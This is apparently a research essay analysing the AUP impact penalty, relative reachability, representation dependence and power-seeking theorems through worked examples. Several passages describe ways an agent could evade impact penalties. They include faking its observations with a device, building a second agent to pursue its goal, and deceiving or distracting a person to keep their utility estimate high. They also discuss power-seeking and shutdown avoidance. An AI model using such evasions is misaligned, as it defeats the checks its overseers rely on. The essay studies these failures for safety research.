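Turner also used two cases to show that relative reachability and attainable utility theory give different results. In one, a person can either rotate a large, forever inaccessible shell of the universe by 180 degrees or ruin the planet except for what that person needs to survive. The rotation changes where the distant stars are in every state the person can then reach, so relative reachability counts it as maximally impactful. But the person could never have done anything with those stars, so ruining the planet is the bigger deal, as attainable utility theory implies.

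Nobody can rotate something inaccessible, so Turner added a physically realistic case. A person in a room can have part of a wall painted yellow, but only now. The person knows no way to remove the paint before the discount factor makes its removal almost irrelevant. The person can also ravage the surrounding environment at any time. Turner says that relative reachability assigns a greater impact to the paint than to ravaging the environment.

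He gives no numbers, but a small example shows how this could happen. Suppose the environment has nine intact configurations, which the person can move between freely, and one ravaged configuration with no way back. The wall is either painted or unpainted, so there are 20 states. If the person turns down the paint, all ten unpainted states are reachable. Painting the wall puts all ten out of reach, for a penalty of 10/20. Ravaging the environment leaves only one of the ten reachable, for a penalty of 9/20. Painting therefore gets the higher penalty, and still would if there were a thousand intact configurations.

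Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, accepted part of this criticism. He agreed that AUP would penalise an ordinary irreversible action, such as painting a wall, much less than relative reachability does, because a utility function tends to depend on only a few aspects of a state. But he pointed out that relative reachability can have the same benefit if it also uses only selected features of the state. In the example, if the only feature is the condition of the environment, there are ten states. Painting the wall then has a penalty of zero and ravaging the environment has a penalty of 9/10, as Turner wanted.

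Somebody has to know that the colour of the wall can be left out. But Turner's verdict also depends on that knowledge, because he applies attainable utility theory with a reasonable interpretation of the person's values. He therefore compares a theory given plenty of information about values with a reachability measure given none.

Turner believed that AUP would get the case right even without human values. He suggested auxiliary goals that reward random combinations of pixels. An agent that would rather not see yellow can look at another part of the room, so the paint hardly changes what it can attain. The 20-state example gives him some support. Suppose an auxiliary function gives each state a random reward between 0 and 1, and attainable utility is the best reward among the reachable states. The best of $n$ such rewards is $n/(n+1)$ on average. The average changes in attainable utility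 are then

$$\text{paint: } 2\left(\tfrac{20}{21}-\tfrac{10}{11}\right)\approx 0.09 \qquad\qquad \text{ravage: } \tfrac{10}{11}-\tfrac{1}{2}\approx 0.41$$

Painting replaces ten options with ten others, and for a random goal, the best option in one set is usually about as good as the best in the other. Ravaging the environment leaves a single option. Measuring impact with random goals therefore ranks the two actions correctly here, while measuring relative reachability over the same 20 states doesn't.

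However, this result depends on how the states are described. If the nine intact configurations count as one state, the same calculation gives 0.27 for painting and 0.17 for ravaging, so painting again has the greater impact. Krakovna later proposed a test for when a penalty keeps its value under such changes in description.

### The agent's abilities as a proxy for ours

Shah also distinguished attainable utility theory from AUP, which had become mixed up in the discussion. The theory is about how an event changes a person's ability to get what that person really wants. AUP is a method for building agents that substitutes stand-in goals for what people really want, and the agent's abilities for people's. Turner had already written in 2018 that the agent's ability to achieve goals was approximately the same as people's. He explained that measuring people's ability would be complicated and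 that using the agent's produced better behaviour.

The approximation is plausible when the agent and the people around it depend on the same things, but less so when they don't. If a robot destroys the only bridge to a town, neither the robot nor the residents can cross. But suppose a household robot that opens the front door by radio drops its owner's key down a drain. Turner lists losing one's keys among the events that matter to a person although no object has changed its identity. The owner can't get in, but the robot can do almost everything it could before. Unless one of the auxiliary goals involves the key or the owner, the penalty will be close to zero.

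AUP also penalises an agent for connecting to the internet, because the connection makes it much more capable, even though people might not consider this a big deal. Turner accepts this result because the penalty measures impact on the agent.

Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, compares AUP with a method that judges actions by their consequences for the person they affect, and also observes that the futures AUP protects are the agent's own options. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) directly measures people's power, which it defines as their capability to attain a wide variety of goals. Its measure starts from the possible states of the world, the actions open to people, and sets of possible human goals that span all of those states, so it still requires a description of the world.

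The commenter riceissa had raised this problem in 2019. To work out how much an action affects people in Turner's sense, an AI would need a detailed understanding of human values and of the concepts people use. Without it, the AI would either do nothing or make many mistakes. Riceissa was also unsure what attainable utility theory would add to safety if researchers knew how to give an AI that understanding.

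Matthew Barnett replied that getting human values slightly wrong might be catastrophic in a utility function that the agent optimises, but probably wouldn't be in an auxiliary set. He cited Turner and colleagues' finding that AUP tends to preserve the agent's ability to optimise the correct reward function even when the auxiliary set doesn't include it. Turner replied that attainable utility theory is a descriptive account of why people find things impactful, and that he hadn't yet discussed what to build. He expected not to need to learn human values, because he thought the most dangerous actions would be the same when judged by unrelated goals, which all depend on power.

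This reply defends the theory but weakens the support the theory gives to the method. Daniel Filan asked why anyone designing a low-impact AI should study what people mean by "impact". He would have started with situations in which an AI might do something undesirable and looked for what they had in common. Turner answered that he started with people's intuitions mostly for ease of exposition, and that those intuitions happened to lead naturally to what we want from a low-impact AI. He also thought that discussions of test cases tended to mix up different safety problems. Even so, if the evidence for AUP is that it handles test cases well, the example of the $20,000 bonus adds little to it.

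### Ghosts and sensors

John Wentworth (johnswentworth) found a problem within the theory. A person who maximises utility maximises the expected value of some function of variables in their model of the world, and those variables needn't correspond to anything real. For example, some people sincerely believe in ghosts and may want the ghosts to be happy.

Suppose an AI tries to preserve the attainable utility of a person who believes in ghosts and wants them to be happy. If this means the utility the person expects, the AI can succeed by deceiving the person into believing there are many happy ghosts. If it means the utility the person actually gets, it isn't clear what the AI should preserve, since no fact about the world determines how happy the ghosts are.

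Turner agreed and added his own example, in which a person is about to drive off a cliff and would realise it after a little more thought. That realisation would lower the person's estimate of what they can attain, so an AI that tries to keep that estimate from falling has a reason to distract the driver. Turner conceded that the definitions weren't good enough for an AI to use as an explicit objective. AUP is supposed to avoid the problem because it doesn't calculate anybody's utility and only discourages the agent from catastrophically disempowering people.

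But the auxiliary goals in AUP are also functions of something in a model, so Wentworth's question applies to them too. In the 2018 version they are functions of the agent's observations. This avoids having to describe the world, but it lets an agent satisfy the goals by controlling what it observes. Turner had already described how an agent might do this. It could build a device that detects which utility function the agent is maximising and displays whatever observations keep its attainable utility unchanged. The agent could then pursue its main goal without penalty. Turner proposed an additional rule against actions that don't contribute to the main goal, which he hoped would rule out such tricks.

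Turner later added a different warning to his 2018 proposal. He had treated reward functions as if they specified goals, which he came to see as a serious misconception about how AI works. He says a reward signal is often closer to a setting for how strongly each experience changes the system. Attainable utility is still well defined, but designers can't assume that a system trained with the AUP penalty will have the goal of avoiding the penalty.

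### What the agent still has to represent

Krakovna asked what it means for a method to be "about" the state of the world. Turner replied that a calculator's output depends on the physical state of the world, since the calculator is a physical object, but the calculation isn't about that state. Shah similarly said that whether he is wearing shoes helps to predict whether he is about to leave the house, but somebody who wants to know why he is leaving should ask about his plans. He added that the AUP penalty does depend on the state, and that it is large if the agent moves to a state in which it has taken over the world.

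The analogy works for the part of a calculator that multiplies, since seven times eight is 56 whether the machine is made of brass or silicon. But somebody had to decide which key stands for seven, and the answer is useful only to a person who knows that decision. That decision is similar to the choice in AUP of auxiliary reward functions and of the states or observations they score.

Turner accepted a requirement of this kind in a note to an essay he published as TurnTrout. He wrote that the ontology can't be ridiculous, such as one that treats everything as a single state. Any other ontology works for attainable utility theory as long as it lets you represent what you care about.

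One of his later theorems makes the relation between states and abilities more exact. In a finite, deterministic environment, the optimal values of every state for every possible reward function determine which states lead to which others. That structure, together with the discount factor, in turn determines the optimal values. A suitable set of reward functions, one per state, is enough to recover the structure. Turner offers this as support for treating abilities as primary and the details of the world as secondary. But it also means that the complete list of attainable utilities contains the same information as the map of states, so using the list doesn't eliminate the description of states. The theorem requires a one-to-one match between old and new states, so it covers renaming states but not splitting one state into several.

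Turner's argument is fairly convincing as an account of human judgement. People seem to care about changes in the world because of what those changes allow or prevent, and they can usually ignore ontology because their concepts already represent what they care about. An AUP agent, however, has only the observations and auxiliary goals that its designers supply. If those don't reflect a change that matters to people, the agent can make the change without a penalty, even if attainable utility theory is correct about why it matters.

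## What happens to the penalty when the same situation is described in more detail

Turner listed "representation-agnostic" among AUP's properties, but nobody could check the claim without knowing what would count as a failure. Krakovna said she hadn't understood the claim, and in 2019, after discussing it with Shah, she proposed a test for it.

The true reward is the reward function that captures everything people care about. A description of the world is compatible with it if the description never merges situations with different true rewards into one state. Suppose people care whether a vase is intact but not what colour it is. A description that records only whether the vase is intact is compatible, and so is one that also records its colour, but one that omits the vase isn't. Krakovna calls an impact measure representation-invariant if it has the same value under every compatible description.

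She had good reason to leave out incompatible descriptions, because one of them treats everything as a single state. Any such penalty is zero under that description, so if it counted, a measure could pass only by being zero everywhere.

Whether the AUP penalty changes when a situation is described in more detail depends on how the designer defines the auxiliary rewards. For example, an auxiliary reward function might give 1 when there is an intact vase in the room. If the designer then refines the description to separate green vases from blue ones, the function still gives 1 for either colour, and the penalty stays the same. But if the designer starts with the finer description and draws the rewards at random, one function might give 0.9 for a blue vase and 0.2 for a green one, which the description without colours could not express. Repainting the vase would then change how much reward the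 agent can attain.

Krakovna concluded that AUP is representation-invariant if and only if its auxiliary rewards are defined on the coarsest compatible description. Every other compatible description refines that one, so a reward function defined on the coarsest description has an equivalent in all the others.

She reached a similar verdict on relative reachability. The usual version fails because it counts single states, and splitting a state changes the list of states to reach. Krakovna mentioned on AXRP that one can also measure the reachability of sets of states. "Intact vase" then becomes a set with a green member and a blue member, and reaching either is enough. This version passes under the same condition as AUP, that the sets come from the coarsest compatible description, so AUP gains no advantage on this test by replacing states with goals.

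### Finding the coarsest description

To merge two situations, a designer has to know that they have the same true reward, but not what that reward is. The designer needs to know that it matters whether the vase is intact and that its colour doesn't matter, without having to know how much people value the vase or even whether they'd prefer it broken. For a real house, the designer would still have to make a very long list of these judgements.

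The coarsest compatible description, taken literally, is also too coarse to use, because it has only one state for each level of true reward. Suppose people value an intact vase and a clean floor equally. An intact vase on a dirty floor then has the same true reward as a broken vase on a clean floor, so the description merges them, and a robot that breaks the vase and mops the floor stays in the same state. The description also merges two rooms that are equally good now, even if a candle is burning under the curtains in one of them, so the state doesn't determine what the agent can attain.

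A workable version would keep the vase separate from the floor and distinguish between situations with different futures. Krakovna probably meant something like this, since her example rewards the vase alone. But the designer would have to know which parts of the world people care about, how those parts change, and which situations are equally good.

### A vase and the air around it

Neither Krakovna nor Turner put numbers on how much the choice of description matters. A small example, which isn't theirs, can supply some.

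A vase is either intact or broken, and once broken it stays broken. A robot can wait, walk past the vase, or break it. An auxiliary reward function gives each state a reward drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, as Turner and colleagues did in their gridworlds. The value of a state is the most reward per step that the robot could collect in the long run, which is the reward of the best state it can reach and stay in. The penalty for an action here is the average absolute difference between the value after that action and the value after waiting. AUP's penalty, averaged over the auxiliary rewards and before scaling by $\lambda$, would approach this number if the auxiliary set were large.

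| Description and rewards | Cost of walking | Cost of breaking the vase |
|---|---|---|
| States record only the vase | 0 | 1/6 |
| States record vase and air; the air pattern is permanent; every state has its own random reward | 4/15 | 1/3 |
| The same states, but rewards depend only on the vase | 0 | 1/6 |
| States record vase and air; the robot can switch between two air patterns; every state has its own random reward | 0 | 2/15 |

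As in the example of the yellow wall, the best of $n$ random rewards is $n/(n+1)$ on average. This is because $n$ random points divide the interval from 0 to 1 into $n+1$ gaps with the same average length, and only the last gap lies above the best point. The calculations also use the identity $|a-b| = 2\max(a,b)-a-b$.

**States that record only the vase.** After waiting or walking, the robot has an intact vase and can still break it later. It has the same two states to choose from in both cases, so walking costs nothing. After breaking the vase it has only one state. The best of two rewards averages 2/3 and a single reward averages 1/2, so breaking costs

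$$\tfrac{2}{3}-\tfrac{1}{2}=\tfrac{1}{6}$$

Half of all random reward functions give the broken vase the higher reward, so breaking it doesn't reduce the attainable reward. For the other half, breaking it reduces the attainable reward by 1/3 on average.

**A permanent air pattern.** Now the state also records the air. The robot's first action, waiting included, settles the air into a pattern that never changes afterwards, and each of the three actions produces a different pattern. Every combination of vase and air has its own independent reward. After waiting, the robot can choose between two states, and the better one has a reward $W$. After walking, it can choose between two entirely different states, and the better one has a reward $M$. Both average 2/3. The larger of $W$ and $M$ is the best of four random rewards, which averages 4/5, so walking costs

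$$\mathbb{E}|W-M| = 2\cdot\tfrac{4}{5}-\tfrac{2}{3}-\tfrac{2}{3}=\tfrac{4}{15}$$

After breaking the vase, the robot has one state, with a reward $B$. The larger of $W$ and $B$ is the best of three:

$$\mathbb{E}|W-B| = 2\cdot\tfrac{3}{4}-\tfrac{2}{3}-\tfrac{1}{2}=\tfrac{1}{3}$$

The penalty for walking past the vase is now 80 percent of the penalty for breaking it. The difference between the two penalties, which gives the robot a reason to spare the vase, has fallen from 1/6 to 1/15. The designer could restore the difference by making $\lambda$ two and a half times as large, but the penalty for walking would then be four times the penalty for breaking the vase under the coarse description. Dividing by the scale from the published formula doesn't help, because the robot's attainable utility after waiting averages 2/3 under both descriptions, so the division multiplies every penalty by 1.5.

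Adding further detail doesn't fix the comparison between walking and breaking. Suppose each permanent air pattern comes in ten variants that the robot can switch between. The penalty is then about 0.046 for walking and about 0.074 for breaking. As the number of variants grows, both penalties shrink towards zero, but the penalty for walking is always more than 60 percent of the penalty for breaking.

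Relative reachability over single states does worse here because it gives both actions the same penalty, as in the earlier air-molecule example. A penalty based on random goals still partly distinguishes the actions, because a robot with two options usually does better than a robot with one.

Measuring the agent's ability to reach sets of states, rather than single states, helps only partly if every possible set counts equally. A random set has a 3/4 chance of containing at least one of the two states available after waiting, and a 1/4 chance of containing neither of the two available after walking. Walking therefore puts 3/16 of all sets out of reach. Breaking the vase leaves a single state, which half of all sets exclude, so it puts 3/8 of all sets out of reach. Under the coarse description, the same calculation gives 0 for walking and 1/4 for breaking the vase. To remove the penalty for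 walking, the designer has to restrict the measure to sets such as "all states with an intact vase", as Krakovna's condition requires.

**Rewards that depend only on the vase.** The air still settles permanently, and the robot's model may still track it in full detail, but each state's reward now depends only on whether the vase is intact. The costs go back to 0 and 1/6. Krakovna made the same point about a chaotic world, in which every action, including doing nothing, leads to different states. If the auxiliary set contains a function that rewards vases, breaking one still makes that function harder to satisfy.

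**Air patterns that the robot can switch between.** There are two patterns, and the robot can get from either one to the other. With an intact vase it can reach all four states, and with a broken vase it can reach two:

$$\tfrac{4}{5}-\tfrac{2}{3}=\tfrac{2}{15}$$

Walking incurs no penalty even if it changes the pattern, because the robot can change it back. But adding detail shrinks the penalty for breaking the vase. With $k$ such patterns that penalty is $\frac{k}{(k+1)(2k+1)}$, which is about 0.0005 for a thousand patterns, because a random goal will almost always have an excellent state among the thousand with a broken vase. Since walking incurs no penalty, the designer could raise $\lambda$ by a factor of about 330 to compensate, but that requires knowing how many patterns the description contains, and it also multiplies the penalty for every other action.

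A more detailed description can make a harmless action look harmful or a harmful one look trivial, depending on whether the agent can undo the extra changes.

### Factors that nobody cares about

Krakovna ranked irrelevant factors first among her concerns about impact measures. She expected that in the real world such measures would mostly respond to heat dissipation, convection currents and the positions of air molecules. She thought AUP with random auxiliary rewards was especially vulnerable to this problem, because most of those rewards would favour particular configurations of air.

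This doesn't take many irrelevant features. Suppose a state records whether the vase is intact, along with 20 yes-or-no facts about the air. There are $2^{21}$ states, and if each has its own random reward, the condition of the vase alone accounts for roughly one two-millionth of the variation in reward. The rest comes from the air, alone or in combination with the vase.

Turner asked Krakovna what would happen if the auxiliary set contained only one function, which gives a reward of 1 as long as the agent is switched on. She replied that she objected to random functions, and this isn't one. The function avoids irrelevant detail, such as the air, because it distinguishes only between on and off. But it doesn't depend on the vase either, so a robot that stays switched on throughout would receive no penalty whether it walked past the vase or broke it.

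Turner also asked how concerns about chaos fit with his claim that AUP doesn't depend on the representation. One reply was that the distribution of reward functions effectively defines a representation. If that representation is too different from the one people care about, the agent will either be unable to do anything significant or be free to cause harm.

Krakovna separated this problem from butterfly effects. If somebody takes a different route to work, different people may eventually be born. Any description that reflects human concerns will distinguish between worlds with different people, so butterfly effects would remain a problem even if AUP were representation-invariant. People ignore such effects largely because they can't predict them. An AI might be able to predict them, and if the penalty exempted them, the AI could cause them on purpose.

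### Moves that the agent can undo

One mathematical result might seem to protect harmless movement. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested AUP in SafeLife, a game in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. They proved a limit on how much attainable utility can differ between two states when the agent can travel between them. If it can certainly get from $s$ to $s'$ in $k_1$ steps and from $s'$ to $s$ in $k_2$ steps, then for every reward function with values between 0 and 1,

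$$\left|V^*(s)-V^*(s')\right| \le \frac{1-\gamma^{\max(k_1,k_2)}}{1-\gamma}$$

For the proof, suppose $s'$ is the better state and the agent is in $s$. The agent can travel to $s'$ in $k_1$ steps and then do as well as if it had started there. In the worst case, it collects no reward on the way, so it loses only the discount for the delay. The same argument works in the other direction.

The SafeLife agents had a discount factor of 0.97. A reward of 1 on every step forever is then worth $1/(1-0.97)\approx 33.3$, which is the largest difference any two states could have. If the agent needs five steps to get from either state to the other, the difference is at most

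$$\frac{1-0.97^5}{0.03}\approx 4.7$$

or 14 percent of the maximum. Turner and colleagues use this result to explain why AUP only lightly penalises actions that are easy to reverse, such as moving a crate that the agent can push back later.

But the proof assumes that the agent returns to exactly the same state. Pushing a crate back is enough if a state records only the positions of the crates, but if it also records the air, the agent never returns to the same state, however carefully it replaces the crate. The number of steps is then effectively infinite and the limit rises to 33.3, which rules nothing out. Turner and colleagues note that irreversible dynamics often make it impossible to preserve access to the initial state. Some SafeLife levels also create new cells at random, so even within the game an agent can't always be sure of restoring the exact grid.

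Turner has said elsewhere that literal reversibility matters little in AUP. That is true if the auxiliary rewards depend only on the crates, because the agent then only has to restore their arrangement. The limit then applies to the coarse states, provided the air doesn't affect how the crates move. A designer who wants to rely on the limit must first choose auxiliary rewards that don't depend on the air.

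### Rewards for what the agent observes

Turner's main reply to the problem of air molecules was that AUP in the real world would use rewards defined on observations rather than states. In the gridworlds, the two are equivalent because the agent sees the whole state. An agent with a camera would have auxiliary rewards for what the camera records. Two arrangements of air that produce the same images would get the same rewards, and Turner said that a difference between the arrangements could not by itself influence the agent's behaviour.

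Defining the auxiliary functions over the robot's observations works in the vase example. If the robot's camera shows the vase but not the air, each auxiliary function assigns one reward to an image of an intact vase and one to an image of a broken vase. The penalty is then 0 for walking and 1/6 for breaking the vase, and nobody has to specify that the air is unimportant.

However, the designer still chose the camera, and its resolution now determines the level of description regardless of what matters to people. A better camera might record dust drifting through a beam of sunlight, which would bring back the problem with the air. Weaker sensors aren't a safe solution either, as Krakovna's example of poisonous gas showed.

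The penalty also depends on which reward functions are chosen for the images. If every distinct image has its own random reward, two photographs of the same room that differ in one pixel get unrelated rewards. Such rewards are also extremely hard to learn when there are many possible images, so the SafeLife experiments used a learned encoder to compress the observations.

Turner's suggestion of random combinations of pixels is better in one respect, since similar images get similar rewards, but similarity here is measured pixel by pixel. Suppose an image has a million pixels with brightness between 0 and 1, and the auxiliary function multiplies each one by an independent random weight that averages zero, then adds the results. The typical change in reward is then proportional to the square root of the sum of the squared changes in brightness. Breaking a distant vase changes 400 pixels by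 0.5 each, which gives $\sqrt{400\times 0.25}=10$. A permanent smear on the lens that darkens every pixel by 0.02 gives $\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000\times 0.0004}=20$. By this measure, the barely visible smear is twice as serious as the broken vase, and it stays in view even when the robot looks away from the vase.

An agent can also satisfy any reward for observations through its sensors, without changing the world.

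### Program length and the choice of language

The 2018 version of AUP, which weights every computable utility function by program length, might seem to remove the designer's choice of description. One commenter defended AUP on similar grounds, arguing that for most utility functions an exact copy made of different atoms would be as good as the original, so the penalty would mostly not depend on which atoms are present.

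What counts as "most" reward functions depends on how they are weighted. If every detailed state has its own random reward, practically every function distinguishes the copy from the original. Weighting by program length favours simpler functions, many of which may well ignore individual atoms, but which functions are simple depends on the programming language.

Suppose one function rewards an intact vase and another rewards a particular pattern in the air, and the agent can observe both. In a language with a built-in command for recognising vases, the vase function takes 2 bits and the air function takes 5, so their weights are 1/4 and 1/32. In a language with a built-in command for the air pattern, the lengths are the other way round. Breaking the vase reduces the attainable utility of the vase function from 1 to 0, and walking does the same to the air function. With only these two functions,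 the penalties are:

| | Walking | Breaking the vase |
|---|---|---|
| Language with a vase command | 1/32 | 1/4 |
| Language with an air command | 1/4 | 1/32 |

Dividing by the penalty for a reference action, such as making a paperclip, rescales both entries in a row and can't change their order.

By a standard result, if a translator between two general-purpose languages takes $c$ bits, a function's shortest program is at most $c$ bits longer in one language than in the other. The function's weight therefore differs by a factor of at most $2^c$. The extra bits are a small proportion of a very long program, but short programs have most of the weight in the AUP penalty. A translator of only 20 bits allows a function's weight to differ by a factor of about a million. So the choice of language partly determines the penalty, as the choice of states did before, although its effect is less visible.

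### Rescaling the rewards

The invariance to rescaling that Turner and colleagues proved is a different property. Rescaling changes the units of the auxiliary reward functions, but not the states or the order in which each function ranks them.

Under the coarse description, the penalty for walking is 0. When the air is described in more detail and every combination of vase and air gets its own reward, the penalty becomes 4/15. A change of units could not produce this increase, because 0 multiplied by any number is still 0. A penalty can therefore be unaffected by the units of reward and still depend heavily on how the designer divides the world into states.

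### Putting in the level of objects

Filan raised the problem with Turner on AXRP in 2021, suggesting that a useful penalty would have to refer to the atmosphere's temperature and pressure, not the position of every molecule. Turner said he wouldn't use either. He wanted auxiliary goals of the same type as an objective that is already partly useful, and such an objective would probably be defined in terms of objects and features. He thought that using the same format as the primary reward should generally work pretty well.

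Filan then asked whether the part of human values that AUP must include is the level of objects at which the reward functions describe the world. Turner agreed, at least for modest uses such as stopping a robot from breaking things.

That is a real concession, though it may add little work, because designers have to write the primary reward in some vocabulary anyway. What the auxiliary goals can cover depends on how broadly one understands "the same format". The primary reward for the robot that carries a box across a room refers only to the box's position. If the auxiliary goals can also refer only to the box, they will leave out the vase for the same reason the primary reward did. If they can refer to objects in general, they may include the vase, but the designer then needs a way of dividing the room into objects that covers more than the task.

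For much more powerful systems, Turner instead expected the greatest loss to come from an AI taking power away from people, and said one should worry about that more than about vases.

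## Whether unrelated goals agree because they all depend on power

Agents with very different final goals tend to want the same means, such as money, energy and freedom from interference, because these help with almost any goal. Researchers call this instrumental convergence. An AI that took over a country's electricity grid would become better at making paperclips, curing diseases and painting walls, so a penalty based on any one of those goals would discourage the takeover. If the danger is this kind of broad gain in ability, the designer could choose the auxiliary goals almost at random.

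Turner offered this defence in 2018, without proof. He suspected that AUP works for advanced agents because power is useful for achieving many different goals, so it hardly matters which goals are in the auxiliary set. When Filan asked on AXRP why preserving the ability to pursue random goals should protect anything people care about, Turner said he hadn't known the formal answer when he wrote the first paper in 2019. He did have intuitive examples, such as that a dead agent can't pursue any goal and that a faster agent can probably pursue most goals better. He began his later work on power partly to find out why AUP should work.

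### A single auxiliary goal

If power is all that matters, one well-chosen goal should be enough. A few random rewards sufficed in the gridworld experiments, which fits this idea. In 2018 Turner suggested two extreme cases.

One such goal is a reward of 1 for every step the agent is switched on. Gathering resources and evading shutdown both make survival more likely, so both would receive a large penalty, provided the designer compares the agent's prospects after a long enough wait. This goal contains no information about human values. But Turner later found that a very capable agent could get around it with a device similar to the one that fakes observations. The device would hold the agent to its original chances of survival whenever it tried only to survive, so the agent could gain power for other purposes without a penalty.

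The other case uses the agent's own primary reward as the only auxiliary function. An agent can't get better at its primary goal without the penalty increasing, since the penalty measures exactly that ability. Turner returned to this version in 2020. He argued that misaligned goals tend to lead to catastrophe because they give agents a reason to seek power, which he called the catastrophic convergence conjecture. In a review he later added to *towards a new impact measure*, his 2018 proposal, he put the idea more simply: unless its goal is "evil", an agent seems to have a reason to hurt people only if doing so makes it better able to achieve that goal. The 2020 penalty is

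$$\lambda\,\frac{\max\left(\mathbb{E}\left[V^*_R(s_a)\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[V^*_R(s_\varnothing)\right],\,0\right)}{V^*_R(s)-Q^*_R(s,\varnothing)}$$

where $s_a$ is the state after the action and $s_\varnothing$ the state after waiting. Losses of ability no longer count, and neither does the reward the agent collects immediately. The denominator is what the agent gives up by waiting for one step when it could have acted optimally. Turner chose it because the original scale grows as the agent becomes more powerful, which shrinks the penalty.

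Suppose a robot earns 1 for each paperclip and can press a button to make one per step. It can also spend one step building a second machine, after which it makes two per step. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, the best plan is to build at once, which is worth $0.9\times 20=18$. Waiting a step first is worth 16.2, and the difference, 1.8, is the denominator. Pressing the button leaves the robot as able to make paperclips as waiting would, so it has no penalty. Building raises the attainable value from 18 to 20, for a penalty of $2\lambda/1.8\approx 1.1\lambda$. Pressing the button forever is worth 10, so for any $\lambda$ above 7.2 the robot makes paperclips without building the second machine, as Turner wanted.

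Turner compared his idea to telling a factory manager to make a lot of paperclips but threatening to fire the manager for increasing capacity. The example works because somebody has already separated making paperclips from expanding production. Shah asked whether the manager could repair a broken machine, make people work longer hours, or find a better source of steel that reduces the defect rate, and he wasn't sure which of these would count as increasing capacity. In a formal model, the formula determines what counts, but the result depends on which states and actions the model includes.

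Krakovna objected that this version no longer protects against ordinary side effects. She imagined an AI that earns reward by designing new viruses in a laboratory. Reading biology textbooks would make it better at its job, so the penalty would discourage reading. Letting a virus escape and cause a pandemic might not make it better at its job, in which case the penalty would not discourage that. Stuart Armstrong found that the agent could also avoid the penalty by building a second agent to pursue the primary goal and restrain the first. Whatever the original agent does next, it can then attain about as much reward as if it had waited, so the penalty disappears.

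Turner largely accepted Armstrong's point. At the end of his 2020 series, he gave a 25 percent chance that a simple formula for avoiding catastrophe exists. In 2021 he said on the AXRP podcast that he leaned towards thinking there was no clean way to stop an agent from wanting power within the framework of utility maximisation.

### The change in an average and the average of changes

These proposals target power, whereas the published AUP penalty measures something slightly different. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, define an agent's power in a state as its average attainable utility across a distribution of reward functions, with two adjustments:

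$$\text{Power}(s)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s)-R(s)\right]$$

The definition subtracts the reward for the current state because the agent can no longer influence it. The factor in front turns the total over all future steps into an average per step, so that power doesn't grow without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. With random rewards, an agent that can move to any of $n$ states and stay there again has a power of $n/(n+1)$. A robot that can still break an intact vase has two such states available, so its power is 2/3.

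A penalty on changes in power would average over the goals first and then take the absolute difference. AUP takes the absolute difference for each goal and then averages:

$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}_R\left[V_R(\text{act})-V_R(\text{wait})\right]\Big|\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_R\,\Big|V_R(\text{act})-V_R(\text{wait})\Big|$$

AUP's penalty is never smaller than the size of the change in power, because gains and losses can cancel in the change in power but not in the penalty. If an action raises one goal's attainable utility by 0.3 and lowers another's by 0.3, power stays the same, but AUP's penalty is 0.3. The two quantities are equal if no goal gains or if no goal loses.

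For the robot that can wait, walk past a vase or break it, the two quantities are as follows.

| Description | Walking: change in power | Walking: AUP | Breaking: change in power | Breaking: AUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase only | 0 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Vase and permanent air pattern | 0 | 4/15 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Vase and two air patterns the robot can switch between | 0 | 0 | 2/15 | 2/15 |

When the air settles permanently, walking swaps two options for two others. Power is 2/3 whether or not the agent walks, but AUP's penalty for walking is 4/15. A penalty on power gives the same results here as when the state representation leaves out the air.

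A penalty on power also does better on the yellow wall, in the version where AUP penalises painting the wall more than ravaging the environment. Painting leaves power unchanged, while ravaging the environment still lowers it by 0.17. The argument from power therefore supports a penalty on power considerably better than it supports AUP as Turner and colleagues published it. Instrumental convergence implies that many goals will gain or lose together, but AUP also penalises actions that merely help some goals at the expense of others.

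That extra sensitivity is sometimes useful. Suppose the robot can permanently exchange the vase for a brick, which it could also break. It again swaps two options for two others, so its power doesn't change. A penalty on power would therefore let it replace everything in the house with equally flexible things that nobody wants. AUP's penalty for the exchange is 4/15, the same as for stirring the air. Neither calculation distinguishes losing a vase from losing an air pattern, because random rewards are no more likely to favor one than the other.

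In *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger doubts that impact measures will do much to align AI systems, but thinks that a better understanding of impact might help researchers check whether a system's optimisation procedure is neutral between objectives.

### Eight ways to be broken

Power depends on the description too. Suppose the states distinguish eight arrangements of the shards of a broken vase, and the robot can push the shards from any arrangement into any other. With the vase intact it can choose among nine states, and once the vase is broken it can choose among eight. Breaking the vase then costs

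$$\tfrac{9}{10}-\tfrac{8}{9}=\tfrac{1}{90}$$

of the robot's power, compared with 1/6 when "broken" was a single state. AUP's penalty is also 1/90, since no goal gains from the loss of an option. The vase is just as broken as before, but the penalty is fifteen times smaller.

If the robot can choose how the vase breaks but can't move the shards afterwards, breaking it leaves only one of the nine states reachable. The penalty is then $9/10-1/2=2/5$. The penalty for the same accident can therefore be 1/90, 1/6 or 2/5, depending on whether the description includes the shards and whether the robot can rearrange them.

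The extra states also make smashing the vase the better choice under most goals. An intact vase is better under half of all random reward functions when there is one broken state, but under only one in nine when there are eight.

Turner's defence was about takeovers, and perhaps a takeover changes an agent's abilities so much that the change would show up under any reasonable description. That seems plausible for an agent that would otherwise be switched off, since "off" is usually one state and a working agent can reach a great many, but this argument also relies on counting states.

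### What "most goals" means in the theorems

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (final version 2021) gives the most exact version of the claim that unrelated goals agree. Turner and colleagues prove that certain symmetries in an environment are enough to make optimal policies tend to seek power, and that many environments where the agent can be shut down have these symmetries.

Suppose an agent cares only about its long-run reward and can either shut down permanently or enter a room with two places to stay. It can end up in any of three states, and there are six ways to assign them the rewards 1, 2 and 3. Shutdown gets the 3 and is the best choice in two of the six. Entering the room is best in the other four, so "most" goals favour staying on.

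The general theorem does the same for any reward function, and for any probability distribution over finitely many of them. It considers every way of redistributing the rewards among the states. If the futures available in one direction include a relabelled copy of those available in another, at least as many redistributions favour the first direction as the second. This holds for every discount factor. But optimal agents don't always maximise power. On AXRP, Turner gave the counterexample of somebody who can teleport to every place on Earth except one. An upgrade would add the missing place, but for most destinations it is better to go there at once than to spend time on the upgrade.

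The theorem is attractive as a defence of arbitrary auxiliary goals because it doesn't require knowing which goals are likely. But it relies on redistributing rewards among states, which requires a list of states.

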